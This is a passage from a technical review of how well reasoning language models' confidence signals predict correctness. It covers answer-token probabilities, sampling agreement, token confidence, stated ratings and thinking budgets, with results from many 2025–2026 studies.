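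The Brier scores suggest that most chosen options had probabilities close to 1 after reasoning. The scores are too large for the two-outcome version defined earlier and appear to add the squared errors over all four options. Under the four-option version, a model that always gave its chosen option a probability of 1 would have an ECE equal to its error rate and a Brier score twice as large. After reasoning, every model's Brier score is between 2.0 and 2.2 times its ECE. For direct answers, the ratio is as high as 4.6.

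The larger rise for wrong answers is harder to interpret, because wrong answers start at a lower probability and have more room to rise. Suppose right answers start at 0.85 and wrong ones at 0.60, and reasoning multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), of every chosen option by 10. Right answers then rise by 13 points to 0.98 and wrong answers by 34 points to 0.94, even though reasoning multiplied the odds of both by the same factor.

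The lower starting point could therefore explain the whole difference. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers that started at the same probability, or measure the change in log-odds. The same-answer comparison can't rule it out, because its expected calibration error (ECE) combines right and wrong answers. It does show that reasoning made the models more overconfident in answers they would have given anyway.

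Multiplying all the odds by the same number would leave the answers in the same order, so AUROC wouldn't change. If reasoning also makes the ranking worse, it must multiply the odds by different amounts for different answers, in a way that doesn't match which answers are correct.

### When the trace implies the answer

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found such a loss of ranking in models that answer questions about images. They tested four models with and without a prompt to think step by step. They also compared Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answered directly, with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model built on the same base.

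The main score, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how much the error rate falls as the least confident answers are thrown out. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table gives the change in this score from the direct model to the reasoning model, for both the final-answer probability and agreement among ten sampled answers.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Ratio for answer probability | Ratio for agreement |
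|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (identifying breeds) | 79% → 77% | 0.71 → 0.12 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 56% → 56% | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert questions) | 38% → 57% | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.11 → 0.46 |
| MathVista (visual maths) | 64% → 80% | 0.43 → 0.01 | 0.35 → 0.77 |

On MathVista, the reasoning model was right much more often, but its answer probability was useless for finding the mistakes that remained.

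Welch and colleagues attribute high final-answer probabilities after reasoning to implicit answer conditioning. By the time the model starts its answer, the trace has usually stated or implied it. After "so the total is 42", the token 42 gets a probability near 1 whether or not the sum is right. The probability then measures how well the answer fits the trace and no longer reflects doubt about the trace itself. Trace length doesn't explain the high probabilities, since longer traces went with lower confidence.

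A test of the explanation used 3,900 OK-VQA questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct had mentioned its answer in its reasoning. Masking every mention and recomputing the probability of the same answer raised the rejection ratio from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

The same test on MathVista was less convincing. Masking raised the ratio only from 0.12 to 0.20, far below the 0.52 without reasoning. A maths trace can determine its answer without stating it, for instance by setting out the last sum, so most of the effect may survive the masking. Masking also removes numbers that the working needs. Random masking pushed the ratio slightly below zero.

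In another experiment, the model answered 200 MathVista questions, then reasoned and answered again over several rounds with all its earlier reasoning and answers still in its context. The first answers had log-probabilities clearly below zero. From the second round on, the earlier answer in the text was enough to raise the log-probabilities of new answers to almost exactly zero, which means a probability of almost 1. Welch and colleagues say that accuracy did not improve to match.

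They also followed the probability of the eventual answer along each MathVista trace and found that it rose almost equally for right and wrong answers. Some rise was unavoidable because they chose which answer to track by how the trace ended, one of the selection effects described in the previous section. But since the rise was nearly the same in both cases, its size does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Fu, Conde and colleagues, by contrast, reported a larger rise for wrong answers.

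Calibration of the answer probability also worsened when models were prompted to reason, with expected calibration error (ECE) rising in 13 of 16 model-benchmark combinations. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, it rose from 0.05 to 0.20. But the ECE of agreement fell in all 16 combinations.

### Does the same happen without images?

Welch and colleagues argue that the effect matters most with images, because a trace can reach a firm conclusion about a picture that is still ambiguous. But researchers working on text have had the same problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a preregistered plan to score token probabilities against correctness, but when the model named an answer during its reasoning, this biased the probabilities that followed. To get around this, Kumaran reads the option probabilities after 95% of the trace.

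Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured answer-token probabilities on maths word problems. The table compares the ECE with the error rate for the reasoning model they tested, Qwen3-8B-Thinking, and for the one Welch and colleagues tested. The ECE equals the error rate when every confidence is 1.

| Model | Benchmark | Error rate | ECE of answer probability |
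|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking (text) | SVAMP | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking (text) | GSM8K | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking (text) | GSMHard | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (images) | MathVista | 0.197 | 0.189 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (images) | Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (images) | MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.434 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (images) | OK-VQA | 0.440 | 0.341 |

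In the text model, the expected calibration error (ECE) and the error rate match to three decimal places, so its low ECE on SVAMP means only that the questions were easy. Saturation does not occur in every model, however. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.30 and an error rate of 0.35 on GSM8K.

The evidence that reasoning damages the ranking is weaker for text. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their parameters, and fitted a combination of six signals to predict correctness. At 8 billion parameters, the answer's log-probability received a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so with reasoning on, a more probable answer counted as a sign of error. At 32 billion, the weight was negative in both modes.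 A signal can receive a negative weight in a combination even when it points the right way on its own, so these weights are less direct evidence than the rankings Welch and colleagues measured.

Theory also gives a reason not to expect the final-answer probability to be well calibrated after reasoning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that standard pretraining will often produce calibrated confidence once answers are grouped by meaning. The argument depends on the pretraining objective, so it doesn't imply good calibration after reinforcement learning. The paper also predicts that chain-of-thought reasoning will break the mechanism that produces calibration.

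Recalibration can lower the ECE of a saturated score without making the score more useful. Ma and colleagues fitted a curve from raw confidence to accuracy, and about 50 labelled examples were enough for a large improvement. But when nearly every raw confidence is 1, the curve can do little more than replace it with the average accuracy. The curve also transfers poorly between datasets. One fitted to Qwen3-4B-Instruct on GSMHard, where the model answered 70% of questions correctly, raised the ECE by 0.24 on GSM8K, where the model answered 94% correctly.

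### Agreement among sampled answers

Agreement is the probability of the most common answer under resampling, estimated as the fraction of K fresh runs that give that answer. It avoids the conditioning problem because each sampled answer comes with its own trace, and measuring it requires only the text of the answers.

Agreement between sampled answers ranks answers well in reasoning models. In the table of rejection ratios, it did better in the reasoning model on three of the four benchmarks and worse on pet breeds. Althoubi drew eight samples per question from Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and found an AUROC of 0.92 on MATH-500 and 0.81 across four other benchmarks. The figures were slightly higher with reasoning off.

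This method requires K full traces per question. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking averaged about 1,400 tokens of reasoning on MathVista, so ten samples use about 14,000 tokens per question. Some studies use much more sampling. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that majority voting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on the AIME 2025 maths competition from 68% to 82%, but required 511 extra traces per question and 100 million extra tokens.

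More samples don't help with committed failures, the repeated mistakes described in the previous section. *Too Consistent to Detect* defines a similar category, the self-consistent error, in which the model's greedy answer is wrong and all 15 sampled answers match it.

A model's samples can often agree on a wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples, drawn 50 at a time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. gpt-4.1 isn't a reasoning model. Prompting the smaller gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step reduced the equivalent figure from 39% to 28%. Shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions. With four options, agreement also can't fall below 25%, even if the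 model is guessing, because the most common answer must make up at least a quarter of the samples.

Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes errors more alike. If n of the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, and nₐ of those give the particular answer a, the chance that two different wrong samples match is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over all wrong answers a

Agreement among wrong answers to a problem is the share of ordered pairs that match. If four of five wrong answers are identical, 12 of the 20 pairs match, so agreement is 0.6. On MATH-500, switching reasoning on raised average agreement from 0.38 to 0.51 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.30 to 0.49 at 32 billion. Agreement rose on all five benchmarks at both sizes. It also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, so the increase doesn't come from the reasoning mode failing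 on a different set of problems.

Reasoning therefore makes wrong majorities more convincing but also rarer. Fewer than half of the samples were right on an average of 37% of problems with reasoning off and 14% with it on. This probably explains why agreement among samples still works as well as it does.

### Averaging confidence over the trace

Another approach uses the token probabilities of the whole trace, which are available from a single run. Ma and colleagues found that averaging token probabilities over the full response gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than using answer-token probabilities in most settings. They attribute this to small differences between correct and incorrect traces that add up over many tokens.

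Their results for Qwen3-8B-Thinking suggest that the geometric mean looks calibrated when its nearly constant score happens to be close to the model's accuracy. Its ECE was 0.018 on GSM8K, 0.033 on SVAMP and 0.128 on GSMHard. All three values are consistent with an average confidence of about 0.94, although accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) similarly found that confidences based on token log-probabilities were mostly above 0.8, whether the answer was right or wrong.

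Fu, Wang and colleagues use the shape of the distribution at each position. Their method, DeepConf, defines the token confidence at position i as

Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σ ln pᵢ(j), summed over the k most probable tokens j

Token confidence, Cᵢ, is the negative mean of the natural log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens at position i. It is high when one token has most of the probability, because the other tokens' log-probabilities are then very negative. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.3, while an even split gives 0.7. Trace confidence is the average of Cᵢ over all the tokens in the trace. Because it can exceed 1, it has to be converted to a probability before calculating expected calibration error (ECE).

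DeepConf is designed to choose among many traces for the same question. With 512 traces from GPT-OSS-120B, plain majority voting scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, and weighting the votes by trace confidence scored 97.1%. Keeping only the 10% of traces with the highest confidence in their last 2,048 tokens scored 99.9%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the same filter raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.9% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%.

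DeepConf can also score a trace by its lowest average confidence over any 2,048-token window. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined this score on 500 maths problems, with 16 traces per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To control for difficulty, Mallappa compared right and wrong traces only within the same problem.

| Score | AUROC on MATH-500 | AUROC on GSM8K |
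|---|---|---|
| Lowest-window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-window confidence with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

After Mallappa removed the part of the score that was predictable from length, the rest was no better than chance. The same was true of the average confidence over the whole trace.

Much of the lowest-window score's dependence on trace length is arithmetic, because a longer trace contains more windows and so its minimum tends to be lower. Averaging within each window would suppress this effect if token confidences were independent, but they drift slowly, and averaging doesn't remove the drift. On MATH-500, the score fell by 0.74 as a trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which removes the drift.

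The audit covers one small model, and only 31 of its MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong traces. Fu, Wang and colleagues reported their gains for larger models on harder problems, where length may matter less. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) also found that confidence in 64-token windows predicted correctness best near the end of the trace. Windows of equal size can't reveal trace length directly, but confidence near the end may still vary with length. Althoubi tested eight models with eight samples per question and found no significant improvement over majority voting in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark. Those tests weighted the votes without discarding any traces, so they didn't test DeepConf's filtering.

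### Choosing a measure and recognising saturation

Agreement across runs is the best of these measures for deciding which answers a person should check, provided that the budget covers the extra runs and there is another way to catch errors the model repeats. To estimate the probability that an answer is right, agreement also needs to be recalibrated on labelled questions of similar difficulty, answered by the same model. Token confidence suits the narrower task of choosing among traces for one question, and it should be compared with trace length.

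The final-answer probability remains useful for models that answer directly. When a model reasons first, this probability mainly measures how strongly the reasoning trace determines the answer. That makes it the right quantity for studying the trace, but a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

The easiest sign of saturation to check from published results is an ECE equal to the error rate. Another is an average final-answer probability above 0.99 for both wrong and right answers. A third check requires a few extra runs. If fresh traces give different answers, each with a probability of 0.99, as in the 60/40 example, the final-answer probability doesn't reflect most of the model's uncertainty.

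Rounding can make saturation look worse than it is. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 both print as 1.00, but the difference between them might still help separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so AUROC should be computed from the unrounded log-probabilities. If this AUROC is also close to 0.5, the probabilities barely rank correct answers above incorrect ones, and recalibration won't fix the ranking.

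## Asking the model for its confidence

A model can also rate its confidence in its own answer. Asking for a rating takes a single run and works with services that return no token probabilities. Ratings may also saturate less than the final-answer probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* compared the two in GPT-4o and two Llama models that reasoned step by step. The token probabilities tended to be higher, and the ratings were often slightly better calibrated. However, ratings depend heavily on how researchers ask for them.

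### Number, range or phrase

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) prompted models to reason to an answer, assess their confidence by reviewing their thinking, and then pick one of ten confidence classes. Each class pairs a phrase with a range, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), and the top class counts as 95% confidence.

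They also tried phrases without ranges, and separately a number alone, between 0 and 1. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder NonambigQA. Each cell gives the ECE first for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, and then for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model trained from the same base on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

| Format of the rating | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
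|---|---|---|
| Phrase with range | 0.129 / 0.042 | 0.297 / 0.195 |
| Phrase only | 0.099 / 0.059 | 0.259 / 0.219 |
| Number only | 0.195 / 0.184 | 0.374 / 0.380 |

The reasoning model's advantage in calibration almost disappears when models give their confidence as a bare number instead of a labelled range. The reasoning model's ECE on TriviaQA rose by 0.14. At most 0.05 of that increase arises because a model can write 100% as a number but can't go above 95% with the ranges. Its AUROC improved, though, from 0.78 with labelled ranges to 0.81 with numbers. So bare numbers may be better for ranking answers, and labelled ranges for estimating how often they are right.

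Whether the prompt asks for a percentage or a probability makes less difference. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tried both on six benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1's ECE changed by less than 0.02 on each, although other models' ECE changed by up to 0.08. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can also ask for a probability for every option and renormalise the numbers if they don't add up to 1.

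Many models use only a few values when they report their confidence. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash twelve factual questions. The model rated its confidence at 100 for eleven answers and 95 for the other, though only eight were correct. On another 24 questions, where it used a scale from 1 to 10, its ratings rose with its accuracy (rank correlation 0.55). The questions and the scale both changed, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

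Models sometimes reply without a usable confidence rating. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* excluded 54 replies in which models wrote "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of a number. It also kept only the questions on which every model gave a usable reply, which cut one set of logic problems from 230 to 86. If unusable replies are more common on hard questions, the remaining scores come from an easier set of questions than the original.

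### When to ask, and whether to ask for reasons

Yoon and colleagues wanted the models to assess their confidence inside the reasoning trace, but three of the six reasoning models rarely did. For those three, the researchers removed the marker that closed the trace and added a sentence beginning "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process". The models then continued reasoning before giving their answers and confidence ratings.

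This forced step had little effect. Removing it from R1-Distill's traces raised ECE from 0.042 to 0.063 on TriviaQA and lowered it from 0.195 to 0.187 on NonambigQA. AUROC fell by 0.02 and 0.03, respectively. Most of the information in the rating apparently came from the model's reasoning about the question.

Researchers can also ask for the rating in a second turn, after the model has answered. Zeng and colleagues found large effects in both directions. On problems from the AIME maths competition, a second turn cut Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's ECE from 0.752 to 0.289. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, it raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE from 0.324 to 0.551. Yoon and colleagues also tried two turns with their ordinary models. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE rose from 0.084 to 0.150, and EXAONE-3.5's fell from 0.130 to 0.118.

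A small change to the wording of the prompt can affect calibration. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K. The model answered 97% of them correctly but stated 84% confidence on average. When they added a request to explain the confidence score, the calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, even though o3 still gave no explanation. The same change did not affect the calibration of three other OpenAI models.

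The measured calibration of a model's stated confidence therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. Comparisons between models are safest when all the models get the same prompt, and are more convincing when they hold across several prompts.

### Reasoning models against their ordinary counterparts

Yoon and colleagues used the labelled ranges to compare six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 questions from each of six datasets: TriviaQA, NonambigQA, and the maths and non-maths parts of two harder multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. They report that the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset.

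That count includes QwQ and the thinking mode of Qwen3, for which the preprint lists identical results on all six datasets. Two different models are unlikely to match to three decimal places on every measure, so this is probably a copying error. Without these two, 24 combinations remain, and the reasoning model had lower ECE, a lower Brier score and higher AUROC in 20 of them. The published count leaves out one of the four exceptions, the maths part of MMLU-Pro, where R1-Distill had an ECE of 0.105 and Qwen2.5-Instruct had 0.094.

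In the other three exceptions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues trace this to the multiple-choice format. The ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, they picked the closest option and stated 85%. Because a missing answer indicated a mistake, these two confidence values were enough to rank the answers fairly well.

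On TriviaQA, the two Qwen-based models were almost equally accurate (71.8% for the ordinary model and 72.7% for R1-Distill), so accuracy can't explain the difference between their ECEs of 0.129 and 0.042. The size of the difference is less certain, because over five resampled sets of questions the ECEs averaged 0.100 and 0.051, with standard deviations of about 0.015.

R1-Distill's advantage on TriviaQA was mostly in the level of its confidence. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence classes, while R1-Distill spread its ratings more widely. R1-Distill's AUROC was only slightly higher (0.782 against 0.769), and the difference was smaller than the variation between resampled sets. The GLM models differed more, with an AUROC of 0.675 for the ordinary model and 0.777 for the reasoning model.

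R1-Distill still rarely chose a class below 50–60%. On NonambigQA it got 49% of the questions right, and its ECE was 0.195.

### What the thinking contributes

To see when calibration improves, Yoon and colleagues cut each trace at every tenth of its length and forced the model to give an answer and a confidence rating. In the reasoning models, most calibration measures improved steadily over the course of the trace. In the ordinary models, most had no significant trend, and a few got worse. The martingale property doesn't rule out such a trend, because these ratings are forced.

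For R1-Distill on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 with no trace to 0.042 with the full trace. Accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points, too little to explain the drop in ECE.

They then had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill's traces to find which parts were responsible. One edit removed the hedges, and another removed the alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the reasoning behind the final answer. R1-Distill then answered and rated its confidence again from the edited text.

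| Trace, on TriviaQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Hedges removed | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Without the hedges, the model became overconfident, but its stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. It almost always stated either 95% or 65%, and most answers at 95% were right while most at 65% were wrong.

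Removing the alternatives and backtracking harmed calibration the most, making the ECE slightly worse than with no trace at all. Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and revising the reasoning contribute most to calibration. But their edit also deleted the evidence against the final answer, leaving a one-sided argument that gave the model less reason to lower its rating. The experiment shows that the rating depends on the contents of the trace, but it doesn't show whether the model would have been as overconfident if it had written a trace without alternatives or backtracking itself.

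A third experiment bears more directly on that question. Yoon and colleagues gave three ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning and prompted them to reason the same way. All three models improved on ECE, Brier score and AUROC on both factual datasets. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 in Qwen2.5, from 0.150 to 0.029 in GLM-4 and from 0.118 to 0.096 in EXAONE-3.5.

The baseline here was the two-turn prompt, which had made GLM-4 worse. The improvement to an ECE of 0.029 is smaller when measured from GLM-4's single-turn ECE of 0.084. The experiment also didn't test three examples of ordinary reasoning, so some of the gain might come from having any examples at all. Still, the result suggests that models can give better ratings without reasoning training. The next section covers the effect of longer thinking alone.

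### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Zeng and colleagues separated the effects of reinforcement learning from those of distillation, which trains a model to imitate the traces of a stronger one. They compared an ordinary model, a distilled model built from the same base, and the distilled model after further reinforcement learning, at both 14 and 32 billion parameters. They also compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. The models gave their confidence as a percentage.

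On maths, science and logic benchmarks, the distilled models had lower ECEs than the ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning lowered them further, even though it used code to train one model and maths to train the other. On graduate-level science questions, for example, ECE at 32 billion parameters fell from 0.411 to 0.217 with distillation and to 0.174 after reinforcement learning.

The results were different on factual questions. On SimpleQA, the 32-billion-parameter models had ECEs of 0.623 (ordinary), 0.702 (distilled) and 0.624 (reinforcement-trained). Reasoning training also made the models decline far fewer questions. Across two factual benchmarks, the ordinary model declined 2,492 times, the distilled one 76 and the reinforcement-trained one 63. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, they were right less than 4% of the time.

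The extra attempts don't fully explain the worse calibration. On questions that all three 32-billion-parameter models attempted, the distilled model was as accurate as the ordinary one but had a higher ECE, 0.640 against 0.591. DeepSeek-R1 was both more accurate and better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 on these shared questions, with an ECE of 0.317 against 0.496.

These results seem to contradict those of Yoon and colleagues, who tested some of the same models on factual questions and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated. The rating format probably explains some of the disagreement, because Yoon and colleagues also found no advantage for R1-Distill over the ordinary model on NonambigQA when the models gave their confidence as numbers alone. SimpleQA is also much harder, and the 32-billion-parameter models answered only 5% to 7% of its questions correctly.

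Zeng and colleagues found that when models produced longer traces on science questions, they were less accurate and stated lower confidence. Calibration stayed about the same up to 10,000 tokens, and beyond that ECE rose modestly in the smaller models. Harder questions tend to produce longer traces, so this pattern doesn't show what would happen if a model thought longer about the same question.

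### How accuracy alone changes calibration error

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. An increase in accuracy then lowers the ECE by the same amount if the ratings don't change. Han and colleagues found that o1, an older OpenAI model, stated an average confidence of 100% on GSM8K and 93% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions. Its accuracy was 96% on the first and 8% on the second, so its calibration error rose from 4% to 83%, although its average confidence differed by only 7 points.

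The same relation gives a rough estimate of the average confidence of the models that Zeng and colleagues tested on AIME. The figures in the fourth column assume that the models are overconfident at every level.

| 32-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.7% | 0.752 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Distilled | 65.7% | 0.240 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Reinforcement-trained | 51.3% | 0.183 | 70% | 0.93 |

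On this estimate, distillation made the model slightly more confident, and its ECE fell because it solved many more problems. Reinforcement learning did more to improve the ratings, since ECE fell further even though accuracy dropped. AUROC doesn't change automatically with accuracy, and it rose at both steps, so the ratings also became more informative on these problems. The SuperGPQA results are less encouraging, because DeepSeek-R1's ECE was 0.267 lower than DeepSeek-V3's, but its accuracy was 21 points higher and its AUROC only 0.01 higher.

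*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* describes LifeEval, a test that nearly removes the effect of accuracy. The model is given a person's sex and current age. It guesses the age at which they will die, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US mortality tables give the true probability.

On LifeEval, five models sold as reasoning models and six chat models from 2024 and 2025 made almost equally good guesses, with average success probabilities of 54.2% and 52.8%. The reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5% and had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037. The chat models stated 66.5% and had an average ECE of 0.150. The two groups aren't well matched, because the chat models include some small ones, but DeepSeek-R1 also had a lower ECE than DeepSeek-V3, at 0.031 compared with 0.124. LifeEval is also limited because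 a model can calculate the probability from what it knows about mortality, which may be easier than judging whether its own reasoning contains a mistake.

As a group, the models adjusted their confidence too little for difficulty. When the guess had to be within one year, they stated 34% confidence, but the true probability was 10%. When it had to be within twenty years, they stated 81%, and the true probability was 92%. People show the same pattern, called the hard-easy effect. Across all six question sets in the study, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. Harder questions would have widened that gap, and easier ones could have reversed it.

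### Leading models in 2026

The most regularly updated calibration figures for leading models come from Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions. The company Scale asks each model for an answer and a percentage, then computes a root-mean-square calibration error:

RMS error = √( Σ (n(b) / N) × (acc(b) − conf(b))² )

This resembles ECE but penalizes large gaps more heavily. With the same bins it can't be smaller than ECE.

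The table gives results from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. It lists the three most accurate models with calibration figures in November 2026, then some older models. The last column is the approximate error a model with the same accuracy would get by stating 100% confidence every time.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 54.8% | 39% | 45.2% |
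| Second | 46.5% | 20% | 53.5% |
| Third | 46.4% | 51% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 75.6% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 20.3% | 34% | 79.7% |

The second and third models are equally accurate, but one has a calibration error of 20% and the other 51%. That difference must come from their confidence ratings, so high accuracy on the exam doesn't guarantee good calibration.

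The top model's calibration error of 39% is lower than the 50% that Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* listed for the most accurate model in August 2025, but the improvement reflects better answers more than better confidence ratings. The 2025 model had 25.3% accuracy, so its error would have been about 75% if it had always claimed to be certain. The current top model's would be only 45%. Expressing doubt therefore lowered the 2025 model's error by about 25 points, compared with about 6 points for the current one.

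Han and colleagues used a different reference, replacing each model's ratings with random numbers between 0 and 100. The random ratings gave an error of 45% for o1 and 36% for o3, whose error was lower because it answered more questions correctly. o3's own ratings gave 34%, hardly better than random, but this was still the second-lowest error on the leaderboard in November 2026. A model that spreads its ratings widely can get a fairly low error on a hard test even if its ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

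The way the exam was built also makes models look more overconfident. A question reached human review only if leading models of the time had failed it, and even a well-calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen from its own mistakes. Newer models may show some of this effect if they make similar mistakes. Where the answer key is wrong, a confident correct answer also counts as overconfidence. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which built the exam with Scale, released a corrected version with some easy questions replaced by harder ones.

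The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* includes miscalibration on this exam among six tests in an index that ranks models by risk. A more accurate model can get a safer score on such a test without becoming any better at recognising its mistakes. AUROC would help separate accuracy from the ability to recognise mistakes, but the leaderboard doesn't report it. The leaderboard also gives no calibration error for some new models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5.

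### Asking the model or training another one

Researchers can train a separate estimator to predict whether the answer is right, instead of asking the model for a rating. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 347,496 traces from six open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained the estimators on 10,000 questions and tested them on separate datasets in medicine, finance, law, maths and general reasoning. They measured stated confidence using Yoon and colleagues' method.

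| Estimator | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.279 | 0.603 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.197 | 0.598 |
| ETTIN, a text classifier that reads the whole trace | 0.160 | 0.672 |
| ETTIN-HGA, which also uses the trace's division into steps | 0.148 | 0.670 |

Stated confidence had the worst calibration of all the methods. ETTIN-HGA had the best calibration, and ETTIN had the best discrimination. ETTIN-HGA's AUROC was only 0.002 lower than ETTIN's, so these two methods show little of the persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration that Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe. But with an AUROC of 0.67, ETTIN-HGA is still a weak detector of mistakes.

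The ECE comparison is unfair to stated confidence because only the trained estimators learned from labelled examples. Recalibrating stated confidence on the same 10,000 questions might remove much of the difference in ECE, but it would not close the gap in AUROC.

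## Setting how long the model thinks

Many developers let users choose how much a reasoning model thinks by setting an effort level, such as low, medium or high, or a limit on thinking tokens. More thinking often raises accuracy, but it can also raise confidence. In a model that is overconfident throughout, extra thinking lowers the expected calibration error (ECE) only if it raises accuracy by more than it raises confidence.

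### Larger budgets and longer traces

The direct test is to give a model the same questions with different token budgets. Comparing naturally long traces with naturally short ones is easier but misleading, because harder questions tend to produce longer traces. Suppose a model always states 80% confidence. It spends 1,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% of them right, and 8,000 tokens on each hard question and gets 40% right. The model is 10 points underconfident on its short traces and 40 points overconfident on its long ones, even if thinking longer about any one question would change nothing.

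Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, varied the thinking budget of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They used budget forcing, adding "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop early and inserting the end-of-thinking marker when the budget ran out. Accuracy declined at the longest budgets. To check that forcing hadn't caused this, they looked at 312 traces that ran past 8,000 tokens naturally. Accuracy was 52.1% for traces of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3% for those of 12,000 to 16,000, a decline close to the one under forcing. But harder questions may produce longer traces, which could explain the entire natural decline, so the similarity doesn't rule out an effect of forcing.

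A model also may not use the thinking budget it is given. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measured cognitive biases at different budgets, and GPT-5.1 averaged between 0 and about 225 thinking tokens across all the settings. If calibration stays flat as the requested budget rises, that might therefore mean only that the amount of thinking hardly changed. Plotting each answer against the tokens it used makes question difficulty a confounder again. Plotting calibration against the average number of tokens used at each setting, over the same questions, avoids both problems.

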